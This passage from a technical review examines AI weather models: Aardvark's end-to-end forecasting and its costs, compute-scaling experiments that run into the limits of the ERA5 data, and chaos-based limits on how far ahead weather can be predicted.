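The exact ratios are unreliable because the years and grids differ. But Aardvark's five-day error in height is more than 50% larger than the ensemble mean's, and those differences are unlikely to explain a gap that big. Aardvark was nearly as accurate as single physics-based forecasts, but clearly less accurate than the ensemble mean, the best product of the same supercomputers.

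### Forecasts for weather stations

For local forecasts, Allen and colleagues compared Aardvark with a version of HRES that they had corrected separately for each station with a scale and an offset fitted to data from 2007–2017. They measured the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the forecast errors. The last two columns of the table show how much the error in one-day forecasts fell when they trained all three parts of Aardvark together for a single purpose.

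| Region | Temperature, against corrected HRES | Wind speed, against corrected HRES | Gain from joint tuning, temperature | Gain from joint tuning, wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All stations | Competitive | Competitive | 6% | 1–2% |
| United States (mainland) | Competitive | Worse | 3% | 1–2% |
| Europe | Competitive | Similar to day 4, then better | 6% | 1–2% |
| West Africa | Better at all lead times | Generally better | 6% | 1–2% |
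| Pacific | Better at all lead times | Slightly worse | 6% | None significant |

In the United States, Aardvark was also compared with the National Digital Forecast Database, the weather service's own local forecast, which draws on more than 30 models and the judgement of human forecasters. Aardvark matched it for temperature and clearly beat it for wind. But Aardvark's decoder had trained on past readings from the same stations used in the test, while the main comparison took the official forecast from the nearest 2 km grid cell without correcting it for the station. Allen and colleagues also compared Aardvark with a corrected version of the official forecast, and they describe Aardvark's performance in that comparison as competitive.

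The results for West Africa and the Pacific may matter more in practice. Many weather services there lack the computers to run a high-resolution regional model, and some issue the raw HRES forecast. A system that improves on corrected HRES for temperature and runs on modest hardware would be useful to them even if it never beat the best forecasts in Europe.

For the joint tuning, Allen and colleagues adjusted the encoder, processor and decoder together, training them only to predict station readings one day ahead. This took two hours on four graphics processors. They compare the gains with those from an ECMWF upgrade that took a large team more than a year and improved surface scores by 2 to 6 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours Aardvark, because an ECMWF upgrade has to work for many variables and lead times at once, whereas each tuned Aardvark predicted one variable at one lead time.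 Most of the gain presumably came from training directly for the desired forecast, since two hours adds little to the original training.

In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin report that they could not reproduce Aardvark's published station scores with the jointly tuned version, which the developers had released for only one lead time. They used the untuned version as their baseline. The gridded results do not depend on the joint tuning, so they are firmer evidence than the station scores.

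### What happens without the satellites

Allen and colleagues also retrained the encoder several times with some of its observations removed. The table shows how much larger the error in the initial state was than with the full set of observations.

| Variable | Without sounders | Without any satellite data | Without stations, ships and balloons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature near the surface | 35% | 76% | 8% |
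| Sea-level pressure | 42% | 124% | 85% |
| Temperature at 850 hPa | 60% | 110% | 5% |
| Geopotential at 500 hPa | 121% | 278% | 64% |

Without satellite data, the error in 500 hPa geopotential is almost four times as large. Most other satellite data matter far less than data from the sounders. For example, removing the instruments that measure wind over the ocean raises the same error by 16 per cent. Observations from the ground matter most for pressure and for geopotential low in the atmosphere, because pressure is easiest to measure with a barometer.

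These experiments are the closest the paper comes to a scaling study. They use the same network each time, so the differences in results come from the observations given to the encoder. Aardvark's weakest variable, 500 hPa geopotential, is also among the most sensitive to missing data. Almeida and colleagues likewise attribute much of Aardvark's error in geopotential and pressure to the initial state. More computing would not supply the observations they note are missing from the encoder's input, which are aircraft reports and radio occultation data (satellite measurements of how the atmosphere bends navigation signals).

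### The running cost

Allen and colleagues report that Aardvark produces a full forecast in about one second on four A100s, a type of graphics processor made by Nvidia for data centres. They put the cost of HRES, including data assimilation, at about 1,000 node-hours, where a node is one of the many separate computers inside a supercomputer. Converted to seconds, that is

1,000 × 3,600 = 3,600,000 node-seconds, against 4 × 1 = 4 processor-seconds

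a ratio of 900,000.

This ratio compares time on unlike devices. An A100 does far more arithmetic per second than one of ECMWF's nodes of that period. The ratio of computing done would be 90,000 if an A100 did the work of 10 nodes, and 9,000 if it did the work of 100. The preprint's abstract gives a much more conservative saving of about a thousand times.

The HRES figure comes from a table in *The development and evaluation process followed at ECMWF to upgrade the IFS* (Buizza, Alonso Balmaseda and colleagues, 2018), which lists 46 minutes on 704 nodes for the analysis and 65 minutes on 352 nodes for the ten-day forecast. That is 540 and 381 node-hours, or 921 in all, so the analysis uses more than half of the computing. (The daily totals in the same table are a poor guide because they seem to count one run of the analysis and two of the forecast.) A learned model that starts from ECMWF's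 analysis replaces only the 381 node-hours of the forecast, while Aardvark replaces both the analysis and the forecast.

One could also argue for a higher figure, because ECMWF's ensemble of data assimilations helps to set the error estimates in the HRES analysis. The ensemble's main step used another 1,880 node-hours per run, which would roughly triple the total, although the centre's ensemble forecast also needs those assimilations. Gupta and colleagues estimate that all of ECMWF's data assimilation uses about 40 per cent of the computing in its daily forecasting.

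Aardvark also produces much less detailed forecasts than HRES. Its grid has 240 points around each circle of latitude and 121 from pole to pole, or 29,040 columns of air, with four levels above the surface. HRES had 6.6 million columns and 137 levels, which gave it about 7,800 times as many points above the surface. Aardvark gives one state of the atmosphere per day for ten days, while HRES calculates the weather every few minutes.

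Some of Aardvark's saving in computing comes from its coarse grid. By the cube rule for grid spacing, a physics-based model with Aardvark's grid and four levels would need about 220,000 times less computing than HRES for the forecast stage, or around six seconds on a single node. Its forecast would be poor, because a physics-based model with so few points would represent storms and the layers of the atmosphere very badly. Coarse forecasts that need little computing have been possible for decades, and Aardvark's advance is to produce one that comes close to GFS.

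The word "desktop" comes from the University of Cambridge's announcement, *Fully AI driven weather prediction system could start revolution in forecasting*, which describes forecasts made "in minutes on a desktop computer". The paper's timing is for four A100 data-centre GPUs, but the desktop claim is plausible. The encoder and the ten networks of the processor contain about 570 million fitted numbers, which take up some 2.3 gigabytes at the usual precision and would fit on an ordinary graphics card. A desktop machine 100 times slower than the four A100s would finish in under two minutes. The announcement is less consistent about speed, calling Aardvark "tens of times faster" than existing systems in its first sentence and thousands of times faster a few paragraphs later.

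### What the running cost leaves out

Allen and colleagues report that training Aardvark took about 100 processor-hours. The encoder needed 13 hours on a machine with four A100s, the processor module 11, and each of the 11 decoders half an hour. At four processor-seconds per forecast, 100 processor-hours would be enough for 90,000 forecasts, or two a day for 123 years. Training therefore accounts for almost all of Aardvark's own computing, although the developers expect a working system to need regular fine-tuning as instruments change.

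Training Aardvark took only 100 hours of device time, about a tenth as much as a single run of HRES. Subich and colleagues report that learned models of GraphCast's size typically take about one processor-year to train, nearly 90 times as long as Aardvark took. The 100 hours cover only the final training, not the trials that led to the design during the 18-month project.

The larger omission is the computing behind ERA5. To reconstruct the weather from 1979 to 2017, ECMWF had to run about 28,000 data assimilations, one for each 12-hour window. If each had needed only a hundredth of the 540 node-hours that the HRES analysis took in 2018, the total would be about 150,000 node-hours, or 1,500 times the device time of Aardvark's training. The real figure could be much higher. Richard Turner, who led the project, called ERA5 "essential for training Aardvark" in the university's announcement.

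How much of the computing behind ERA5 to count toward Aardvark's total depends on the question. A weather service deciding whether to run such a model can ignore it, because ECMWF made ERA5 for many users and would have made it without Aardvark. But it does count when asking whether forecasting can do without supercomputers, because Aardvark was trained on ERA5, which was produced on one.

Reanalysis also limits accuracy. Gupta and colleagues, who trained a similar encoder, expect the encoder's quality to be limited largely by the quality of the reanalysis it was trained to reproduce. A better reanalysis, made with more computing or better assimilation, could improve the learned model without changing its network. Reanalysis limits Aardvark's station forecasts less, because the decoder and the joint tuning use actual readings.

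Some developers have tried to remove the dependence on reanalysis. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) presents ObsCast, which learns to fill in a grid using only weather station observations as its targets, then learns to forecast on that grid. ECMWF's experimental direct-observation system also trains without reanalysis. If such systems become as accurate as those trained on ERA5, the computing needed to produce reanalysis data will matter much less.

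### Why the result does not give a slope

Aardvark shows that a good learned design can approach the accuracy of an established forecast with thousands of times less computing at forecast time. Allen and colleagues trained one size of each network and did not compare models trained with different amounts of compute, so their results can't be used to estimate a scaling exponent or how much better Aardvark would be with ten times the training compute.

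There are hints that a larger network alone would not have helped much. The 11 years of satellite observations contain only about 4,000 days, and the encoder went through them up to 150 times. Allen and colleagues worried about overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and then does worse on new ones, so they kept the window of observations as short as they could and stopped training when errors on held-out data no longer improved. A bigger encoder might have memorised those few days sooner, but only an experiment could show whether it would.

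Aardvark's developers propose more kinds of observations, a finer grid and ensembles as next steps, and the preprint also lists more sophisticated networks. Finer grids and ensembles both take more computing, so the developers evidently expect some uses of it to improve forecasts, but they do not estimate the gains. Google's WeatherNext 3 has since combined raw observations with higher resolution.

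Almeida and colleagues came closest to testing this when they gave the published Aardvark more training and turned it into a 49-member ensemble. They kept the grid and the observations, added random variation to the encoder and processor, and trained with CRPS instead of squared error. For the gridded forecasts, the extra training took about 65 hours on A100s and about 100 more on newer, faster processors, which more than doubled the original training compute. The RMSE of the ensemble mean was on average 11 per cent lower than that of the original forecast, with reductions of 8 per cent on day one and 14 per cent on day ten.

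Those numbers can't be used to estimate a scaling exponent because too much changed at once. The ensemble runs the processor 49 times for each forecast, the training had a new objective, and averaging the members lowers RMSE for the same reason that blurring does. Almeida and colleagues credit the averaging. The experiment does show that better forecasts than the published Aardvark's are possible with the same coarse grid and few observations.

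The ensemble was also more useful for decisions. Almeida and colleagues measured how much people would save by using the forecast to decide whether to pay for protection against unusually high or low values, such as temperatures on the hottest tenth of days. The scale runs from 0 for relying on long-term averages to 1 for a perfect forecast. By day ten the original Aardvark scored 0.07 at best and the ensemble 0.32. A single forecast can only give a yes or no, and a blurred one will seldom predict an extreme.

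ECMWF's physics-based ensemble scored better throughout. The Aardvark ensemble's CRPS was 71 per cent higher on day one and 9 to 17 per cent higher by day ten. Almeida and colleagues attribute part of the gap, especially in the first days, to Aardvark's 1.5° grid and the small share of observations it used. A finer grid would take more computing, but neither they nor Allen and colleagues have measured how much a finer grid or more observations would narrow the gap.

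## Controlled experiments on model size, data and training compute

Two research groups published experiments in 2026 that measure how fast forecast error falls as training compute grows, which Aardvark's result cannot show. Both groups started their networks from ERA5 states and scored them against ERA5, so the results do not reflect errors in a real initial state.

### Fixed budgets and the best size for each

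A developer can use extra training compute for a larger network or for a longer run. A larger network has more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and does more arithmetic on each training sample. A longer run processes more samples. In these experiments a sample is one global state of the atmosphere paired with the state six hours later. For most designs the total is roughly

C ≈ k·N·S

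where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters, S the number of samples processed and k a constant that depends on the design. At a fixed C, a network twice as large can process only half as many samples.

Researchers took their method for finding the best split from work on language models. They choose a compute budget, train networks of several sizes, and stop each one when it has used up the budget. They then measure its error on a year of weather that they kept out of the training data. The smallest networks process plenty of samples but have too few parameters to make full use of them. The largest stop before they have learned much. Plotted against the logarithm of size, the errors form a U, to which the researchers fit a parabola:

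L = p(log N)² + q(log N) + r

The parabola's lowest point, at log N = −q/(2p), gives the best model size and the lowest error achievable with that compute budget. The fit is repeated at many budgets, and the lowest errors are plotted against budget on logarithmic axes. A straight line through these points is the compute-optimal scaling law.

*On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, by Subramanian and colleagues, applies the method to a single design. One of their networks, with 115 million parameters, used 3 × 10¹⁹ operations to process about 650,000 samples, so k is roughly 400,000. The table uses that value to show the choices at their largest fitted budget, 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. One pass through their training data, the hourly ERA5 states from 1979 to 2016, is about 333,000 samples.

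| Parameters | Samples processed | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 2.5 million | 7.5 |
| 115 million | 1.3 million | 3.9 |
| 204 million | 740,000 | 2.2 |
| 457 million | 330,000 | 1.0 |

Such experiments are easy to get wrong. According to Yu and colleagues, the first large study of language models, in 2020, found that the best model size grows with training compute C as C^0.73, and the best amount of data as only C^0.27. Two years later, a second group revised those exponents and, as Kiefer and colleagues explain, found that the best networks were smaller and trained on far more text.

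The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters, complicates these experiments. Developers usually lower it gradually, and a run does best if the rate reaches its minimum just as training ends. A run planned for one budget therefore doesn't reliably show how the network would do with a shorter or longer one, so the classical method needs a new run for every combination of model size and budget. Subramanian and colleagues avoided this by keeping the rate constant and dropping it to zero over the last 5 per cent of the run. To reach the next budget, they resumed training from the network as it was before the drop. On the 115-million-parameter network, this gave lower errors than the usual gradual schedule at every run length and learning rate they tried. Their main experiments took about 4,000 GPU-hours (hours of graphics-processor time), roughly a hundredth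 of what Yu and colleagues used.

### Earlier results that seemed to conflict

Before 2026, the evidence on scaling came from studies that did not look for the best model size for each compute budget. In *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024) trained versions of Microsoft's Aurora model with 113 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They fitted a power law to the versions' errors after 5,000 GPU-hours each and reported that error fell by about 6 per cent for every tenfold increase in size.

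All the versions behind that 6 per cent figure used the same amount of processor time, and the larger ones processed fewer samples. The comparison is therefore close to a U-shaped curve of error against model size at a single compute budget, and it shows that the best size for that budget was towards the large end of the range. The 6 per cent does not measure how much the error would fall with more compute, such as ten times the budget.

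Karlbauer, Maddix and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing and Contrasting DLWP Backbones on Navier-Stokes and Atmospheric Dynamics*, found less encouraging results. They trained 179 models, each three times, with between 50,000 and 128 million parameters. Errors fell as the models grew, but for every design except U-Net, an older type, they began to rise again beyond a certain size, which differed between designs.

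Karlbauer and colleagues used samples with 8 variables on a grid of 64 by 32 points. Each held about 1/4,500 as many values as the samples Subramanian and colleagues used, which had 71 variables on a quarter-degree grid. Karlbauer and colleagues also found that the oversized models stopped improving during training, and they suspect that the training procedure got stuck. The stall is a failure to fit the training data, so it is weak evidence of a limit on what a well-trained large model could do.

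Yu and colleagues mention one more study from this period, on a transformer model called Stormer, which also followed a single design.

### What five designs gained from more samples

Yu and colleagues trained five well-known designs under the same conditions, using ERA5 data from 1979 to 2020 with four states a day, and tested them on data from 2021. They scored all five with the same weighted squared error for a six-hour forecast. Two of the designs, Aurora and Huawei's Pangu, are Swin transformers, which divide the global map into small patches and exchange information between patches within a window that shifts from layer to layer. GraphCast passes information along a mesh of points, and ECMWF's AIFS combines a mesh with a transformer. SFNO breaks weather patterns into waves around the globe.

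For a network of a given size, error fell as a power of the number of samples processed. The table below lists each design's fitted exponent, the effect of ten times as many samples on squared error and on RMSE, and the share of the graphics processor's peak speed it reached in training.

| Design | Data exponent | Squared error divided by | RMSE divided by | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
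| Aurora | 0.51 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 37% |
| AIFS | 0.46 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.7% |
| Pangu | 0.43 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 0.33% |
| GraphCast | 0.36 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| SFNO | 0.34 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.02% |

The headline figure is Aurora's. Ten times the samples divides its squared error by 10^0.51, or 3.2, and its RMSE by 1.8.

"Data" in this result means samples processed during training, counted with repeats, so a run that goes through the same 40 years twice has doubled its data without including any new weather. An archive with four states a day from 1979 to 2020 holds about 61,000 samples. A run can go from 5,000 samples to 50,000 without repeating any, but the next tenfold increase, to 500,000, would need about eight passes through the archive. According to Subramanian and colleagues, the runs in this study lasted less than one pass, so the fitted exponents describe training without repeated samples.

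These exponents are also too steep to use as general estimates of the gain from more compute. A large network improves fastest early in training, when it has processed few samples for its size, and many of the networks here were still at that stage. Aurora's exponent of 0.51 applies to compute as well as samples only if the network's size is fixed, because ten times the samples then takes ten times the compute. A developer who had already chosen the best size for each compute budget would see a smaller gain.

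Larger networks had lower errors when the number of training samples was held fixed. After 15 terabytes of training data, extra parameters helped Pangu less than they helped the other designs, but they helped Pangu more after 30 terabytes than after 15.

The last column of the table matters for hardware cost. GraphCast had the lowest error for a given number of parameters, but it spends much of its time moving data between memory and processor. Aurora's share of peak speed was 36 times GraphCast's. SFNO and Pangu were slow mainly because the software couldn't supply data fast enough, and both ran faster on artificial data. A scaling law in FLOPs doesn't account for these differences in speed, so two designs with the same curve could differ greatly in cost.

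### One design across a thousandfold range of compute

Subramanian and colleagues chose a plain Swin transformer with few features specific to weather, so that their results would depend as little as possible on details of design. They trained 15 sizes, from 0.7 million to 457 million parameters, at budgets from 6 × 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. The parabolas had clear lowest points, which gave three power laws:

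best size ∝ C^0.584

samples processed ∝ C^0.431

squared error ∝ C^(−0.217)

With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore make the network 3.8 times as large and train it on 2.7 times as many samples. This reduces the squared error by 39 per cent and the RMSE by 22 per cent, an exponent of about 0.11 for RMSE. Halving the RMSE would take roughly 600 times the compute.

This slope is much steeper than in the record of physics-based forecasting, where most exponents were below 0.04. However, those exponents mostly describe forecasts several days ahead from imperfect initial states, while this one describes forecasts six hours ahead from an ERA5 state. Kiefer and colleagues also found that the slope flattens at longer lead times. The evidence therefore supports only the modest conclusion that, within this range of budgets, more training compute clearly improved the network's six-hour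 step.

The gain also varied between weather variables. The table shows how much RMSE falls with ten times the compute, calculated from the exponents that Subramanian and colleagues report for squared error.

| Variables | Exponent for squared error | Fall in RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure and geopotential | 0.39–0.43 | 36–39% |
| Wind and temperature | 0.24–0.25 | 24–25% |
| Moisture | 0.19–0.21 | 20–21% |

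A plausible reason is that geopotential varies smoothly across the map while moisture has fine structure, though the researchers did not test this.

Repeating the analysis with a different weighting of the variables changed the exponent for the best model size only from 0.584 to 0.589, and the exponent for squared error from 0.217 to 0.225. The slope therefore depends little on how the variables are averaged.

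Subramanian and colleagues also tested the best network at each of several compute budgets on Typhoon Hagibis, which reached Japan on 12 October 2019. All of the networks reproduced the storm's structure one day ahead. At three and five days ahead, those trained with the least compute produced broken fields with visible patch edges, while those trained with the most produced a realistic cyclone. The test covered only one storm, and the researchers think some of the small networks stopped training too soon.

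### GraphCast's accuracy for a fraction of the compute

Of the networks trained with 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, the one closest to the best size had 204 million parameters. It matched GraphCast on most variables in forecasts for 2020, with near-surface temperature the main exception. GraphCast's training compute had not been part of the comparison in its own paper, so Subramanian and colleagues estimated it from the published code:

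- One forward pass, in which the network makes a single prediction, takes 2.97 × 10¹³ operations.
- The main training had 300,000 steps of 32 samples each, or 9.6 million forward passes, which comes to 2.85 × 10²⁰ operations.
- Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, for a total of 8.55 × 10²⁰.
- Fine-tuning on forecasts of 2 to 12 steps adds about 2.2 × 10²⁰.

GraphCast's training took about 10²¹ operations in total, some 17 times the new network's 6 × 10¹⁹. To match GraphCast at longer lead times, the new network also had to train on eight-step forecasts during the final drop in learning rate. This raised its total to 8.4 × 10¹⁹ and lowered the ratio to about 13. Multi-step training reduced RMSE for both networks partly by blurring their forecasts, so the blurring gave neither an advantage.

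The two networks differed more in training time than in number of operations. GraphCast trained for about four weeks on 32 of Google's processors, and the new network trained for about six hours on 32 A100s, which are of a comparable generation. The new network needed about 192 processor-hours, only about twice as many as Aardvark's training took, even though its grid is much finer.

Part of the saving came from a better split of compute between model size and training data. GraphCast has only 37 million parameters and processed 13 times as many samples as the new network. Another part came from a design that suits the hardware. Both changes lower the error at any given amount of compute, so neither is an effect of adding compute.

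### Why the two groups give different advice

Yu and colleagues advise developers with more compute to lengthen training before enlarging the network, but Subramanian and colleagues found that the best network size grows slightly faster than the number of samples. Yu and colleagues also found that wide networks, which hold more numbers at each point, beat deep ones, which have more layers, whereas Subramanian and colleagues found a slight advantage for deep ones.

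The difference in compute budgets probably explains much of the disagreement about model size. Yu and colleagues went up to about 10¹⁸ operations, a sixtieth of the largest budget that Subramanian and colleagues fitted. Extending the Subramanian power law down to 10¹⁸ gives a best size of about 14 million parameters, and most of the networks Yu and colleagues trained were far larger. Their smallest Pangu version had 259 million parameters, and all but one of their Aurora versions had between 12 million and 365 million. The constant k differs between designs, so 14 million is only a rough guide, but networks several times too large for their budget would do better with fewer parameters and more samples.

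The shapes of the curves fit this explanation. For most of the designs, Yu and colleagues saw mainly the side of the U where error falls as samples increase, because they could not make the networks small enough to see the side where it rises. Aurora's width, for example, can't go below 64. For Pangu, they found a clear relationship between error and samples but not between error and compute, as one would expect if every version was much too large. Their advice is sound for someone with a similar compute budget, but their results are weaker evidence about how to divide a budget a hundred times bigger.

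On width and depth, the two groups hardly tested the same shapes. Yu and colleagues mostly compared narrow networks with less narrow ones, such as an Aurora of width 128 with one of width 256 and a quarter as many layers. Subramanian and colleagues compared four networks of about 150 million parameters after equally long training:

| Width | Layers | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 48 | 0.0077 |
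| 768 | 22 | 0.0074 |
| 1,024 | 12 | 0.0075 |
| 1,536 | 5 | 0.0086 |

The middle two are nearly equal, and only the very shallow network does badly. It may be that a width of 128 is too narrow to represent the state of the atmosphere and a few hundred is enough, which would explain both sets of results. Subramanian and colleagues similarly suggest that narrow networks are a bottleneck at small budgets and that extra layers become useful once that bottleneck is removed, but they did not test this separately.

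GraphCast and SFNO did well with a single layer of their main type, which leads Yu and colleagues to suggest that a linear model can approximate well how the weather changes over six hours. This conclusion seems too strong, because even one such layer contains nonlinear steps, and GraphCast has more nonlinear steps before and after it.

### Where the archive runs out

Subramanian and colleagues then tested their scaling law on training runs larger than those they had fitted it to. For 3 × 10²⁰ operations, the law gave a model size of 379 million parameters, and they trained a network with 385 million. For 2.25 × 10²¹ operations, it gave 1.23 billion, and they trained one with 1.24 billion. The larger run took about 5,000 GPU-hours, more than all the experiments used to fit the law.

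Both networks had higher errors than the fitted trend predicted. At 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, the network nearest the best size had a squared error of 0.0068, in units that put all variables on a common scale. Extending the fitted slope from there gives about 0.0041 for the smaller new run and 0.0027 for the larger, but the errors of both levelled off at around 0.005. The larger run used 7.5 times as much compute, and any benefit was too small to show at that precision.

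The likely cause is overfitting. The best number of training samples grows with training compute, but ERA5 does not, so following the fitted laws means training on the same weather more and more times. The table gives the number of passes calculated from those laws, including for a hypothetical network with 10 billion parameters.

| Training compute | Best size | Passes through the data | Result |
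|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 14 million | 0.5 | Within the fitted range |
| 10¹⁹ | 52 million | 1.4 | Within the fitted range |
| 3 × 10²⁰ | 379 million | 6 | Missed the target |
| 2.25 × 10²¹ | 1.23 billion | 14 | Missed the target |
| 8 × 10²² | 10 billion | 65 | Not tried |

The best evidence for overfitting comes from comparing the error on the training data with the error on held-out weather from other years. The two errors fell together in all the runs within the fitted range. In the two larger runs, the training error kept falling until it was close to the value the law projected, but the held-out error stopped falling. Karlbauer and colleagues saw a different failure, in which the training itself stalled.

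Subramanian and colleagues tried to improve the largest network with stronger regularisation, which discourages memorising. They switched off a random tenth of the network's internal values at each training step and increased a penalty on large parameters a thousandfold. The gap between the errors on training and held-out weather shrank, but the held-out error levelled off near 0.006, slightly worse than before, and they stopped the run early.

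They tried only one such setting, and further tuning at that size was too expensive, so a better-tuned network might get closer to the target. The parabolas for the two largest budgets used to fit the law were already flatter and matched the results less closely, which made the best size harder to locate. Still, a poorly tuned training run would not normally reach the projected error on its training data, and limited data explains that pattern better than anything else the researchers considered.

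The limit matters for other designs too. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* lists the training data of ten learned models, and only Aurora used data besides ERA5 for its main training. Developers have already built weather models with billions of parameters, such as AERIS. Training GraphCast took about 10²¹ operations, more than the compute budget at which Subramanian and colleagues first missed their target.

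Waiting for new weather data won't help much. Each year adds about 8,800 hourly states to the 333,000 that Subramanian and colleagues used, and neighbouring hours are much alike. A better reanalysis such as ERA6 can improve the record of past decades, but it doesn't add new weather to them. The 22 per cent fall in RMSE for each tenfold increase in compute is therefore a good estimate for budgets up to about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, but too optimistic above that unless developers find other data.

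### Adding simulated weather

Physics-based models can supply training data on weather that never happened. Bodnar and colleagues trained Aurora on several mixtures of data and tested each version on ERA5 for 2021, without further tuning. Adding climate simulations to ERA5 reduced the error for almost every variable, even though the simulations are less accurate than a reanalysis. The mixture they chose, which also included forecasts and the initial states of the United States' GFS, did best overall. In a second test, against ECMWF's analyses for 2022, the added data cut errors for extreme surface values by up to 35 per cent. Forecasts of extremes improved most, possibly because simulations contain more rare events than the historical record.

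Training on the largest mixture of datasets, however, often gave worse results than training on ERA5 alone. Bodnar and colleagues suggest that some of the added data matched the test poorly, since one dataset had a much coarser grid and another covered only three levels near the ground. They also think the network may have needed longer training to benefit from so much data. More computing would solve the problem only if the second explanation is correct. Beucler and colleagues expect developers to focus less on scale alone and more on how to combine diverse data.

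A learned model can also generate the extra training data. Martin, Brenowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Range Distillation*, ran an existing learned model of the atmosphere and ocean for 90 simulated years from each of 200 starting dates, which took four hours on 96 graphics processors. After discarding unstable runs and setting others aside for testing, they had about 11,000 simulated years for training. They then trained a second network to forecast the average weather of days 25 to 31 in a single step.

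Data is especially scarce for four-week forecasts, because those that start a few days apart are nearly the same example. A version trained on 40 simulated years, about the length of the ERA5 record, began to overfit, while one trained on 11,000 years did not and had a 14 per cent lower CRPS for near-surface temperature. To test whether variety or quantity was responsible, Martin and colleagues trained a network on 40 years' worth of samples picked at random from the whole simulation. It did better than one trained on 100 consecutive years, so the variety of the weather mattered more than the number of samples.

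This turns computing into training data, which eases the limit that Subramanian and colleagues ran into. However, using 275 times as much data reduced the error by only 14 per cent, and the improvement did not follow a power law. Martin and colleagues kept the network the same size throughout, so a larger one might have gained more. The 11,000 years may also have already covered most of what the first model could simulate. The 14 per cent reduction was measured on more simulated weather from that same model. After further training on ERA5, the network's forecasts of real weather were competitive with ECMWF's ensemble at this range, and training on the simulation first gave better results than training on ERA5 alone.

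No one has shown that the same approach would lower the plateau for six-hour forecasts. For a network to learn more than it could from ERA5 alone, the extra simulated weather would have to be accurate enough over six hours, and the model that Martin and colleagues used simulates only eight atmospheric variables.

### Networks trained to give probabilities

Both groups derived their scaling laws from networks that produce a single forecast, mostly trained on squared or absolute error. Centres increasingly want ensembles, and a network trained on CRPS must also learn how uncertain each forecast is. Subramanian and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work and say such networks may scale differently.

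Yu and colleagues partly checked this by forming ensembles from GraphCast networks of three sizes and scoring them with CRPS, although they had not trained the networks for that purpose. The scores followed roughly the same scaling relationships as squared error. But once a network's squared error had levelled off, further training made its CRPS slightly worse. Extra training on squared error may therefore stop helping an ensemble somewhat before it stops helping a single forecast.

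## Limits set by chaos and by the starting state

The scaling laws in the previous section describe forecasts six hours ahead from an ERA5 state. Most people want forecasts for the coming days, and by then errors in the initial state have had time to grow. How much a larger network can improve a five-day or ten-day forecast depends on where the forecast's error comes from.

### Where forecast error comes from

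Some of the forecast error is already in the initial state, and some comes from the model, whose equations or neural network only approximate how the atmosphere changes. The rest comes from disturbances too small to observe, such as the start of a shower, which can grow until they alter the weather across a continent.

A larger forecast network mainly reduces the part of the forecast error that comes from the model. If the analysis puts a storm 50 km too far west, even a perfect model will start with the storm in the wrong place. A network can learn to compensate for errors that analyses tend to repeat, but not for random ones. A larger network for building the initial state, like Aardvark's encoder, might reduce the initial error, though it can't recover what the observations missed.

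### How errors grow

In the simplest picture, a small error e₀ doubles every D days, and the forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerable size E. The useful range is then

T = D·log₂(E/e₀)

Halving the initial error extends a forecast by the time the error takes to double. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) estimate that the energy of the wind differences between ensemble members doubles in about one day in today's forecasts. Energy is proportional to the square of wind speed, so the typical wind error doubles in about two days. Halving the initial error therefore adds about two days, halving it again adds two more, and cutting it to a tenth of its original size adds about 6.6 days in total. If error always grew at this rate, a sufficiently accurate initial state would allow a useful forecast at any lead time.

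The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this picture fails for very small errors, because errors in small features double faster than errors in large ones and then spread to larger features. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) reports that whether the forecast range in Lorenz's model is finite depends on how the wind's energy is divided among features of different sizes. If the energy falls off as k^(−p), where k is the wavenumber (the number of waves that fit around the globe), the range is finite for p below 3 and may be unlimited for p above 3.

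A rough calculation shows why 3 is the dividing line. The time an eddy takes to turn over, which is also roughly the time its errors take to spoil eddies twice as large, is proportional to

[k³·k^(−p)]^(−1/2) = k^(−(3−p)/2)

For features smaller than about 400 km, p is close to 5/3, so each halving of size multiplies this time by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63. Suppose errors need one day to spread from features 200 km across to features 400 km across. Errors that start in ever smaller features then need

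1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.16 + … = 1/(1 − 0.63) = 2.7 days

to get to 400 km. A forecaster who knew the position of every gust would gain less than three days over one who knew nothing below 400 km. For larger features p is close to 3 and the steps don't shorten, but only about five doublings separate 400 km from the largest weather systems, so the total is still finite. This is the butterfly effect in the strict sense. Ordinary chaos makes a forecast sensitive to its initial state, whereas here no improvement of the initial state can push the forecast past a fixed horizon.

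### Starting from a nearly perfect state

Zhang and colleagues looked for this horizon in ECMWF's physics-based model at its full 9 km grid spacing. They ran ten-member ensembles for 20 days from six dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. In one set of ensembles, the members' starting states differed by as much as the real uncertainty in ECMWF's analysis, and in the other by a tenth as much. All members used the same unaltered model, so none of the spread between them came from model error.

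With realistic differences in the starting state, after 10 to 12 days the ensemble members differed from one another about as much as randomly chosen weather for the season. With the smaller differences, this took 14 to 15 days. Making the starting differences ten times smaller extended predictability by three to five days, well short of the 6.6 days expected if errors doubled at a steady rate. Features under 200 km lost their predictability within 3 days, those under 400 km within 5 days and those under 1,000 km within 10 days.

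Zhang and colleagues fitted the growth with the equation

dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε)

where ε is the error energy as a share of its maximum, a is the growth rate of errors in large weather systems, and b stands for error that keeps arriving from small scales. (Other researchers use b to measure model error, but here the model was perfect by construction.) Starting from ε₀, the time to reach a given ε is

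T = 1/(a + b) · ln[ (aε + b)(1 − ε₀) / ((aε₀ + b)(1 − ε)) ]

As ε₀ shrinks, T grows without limit if b is zero but approaches a ceiling if b has any positive value. The table shows the days until ε reaches 0.9, with a = 0.7 per day, ε₀ = 0.01 for today's initial state, and a value of b chosen to resemble the experiment.

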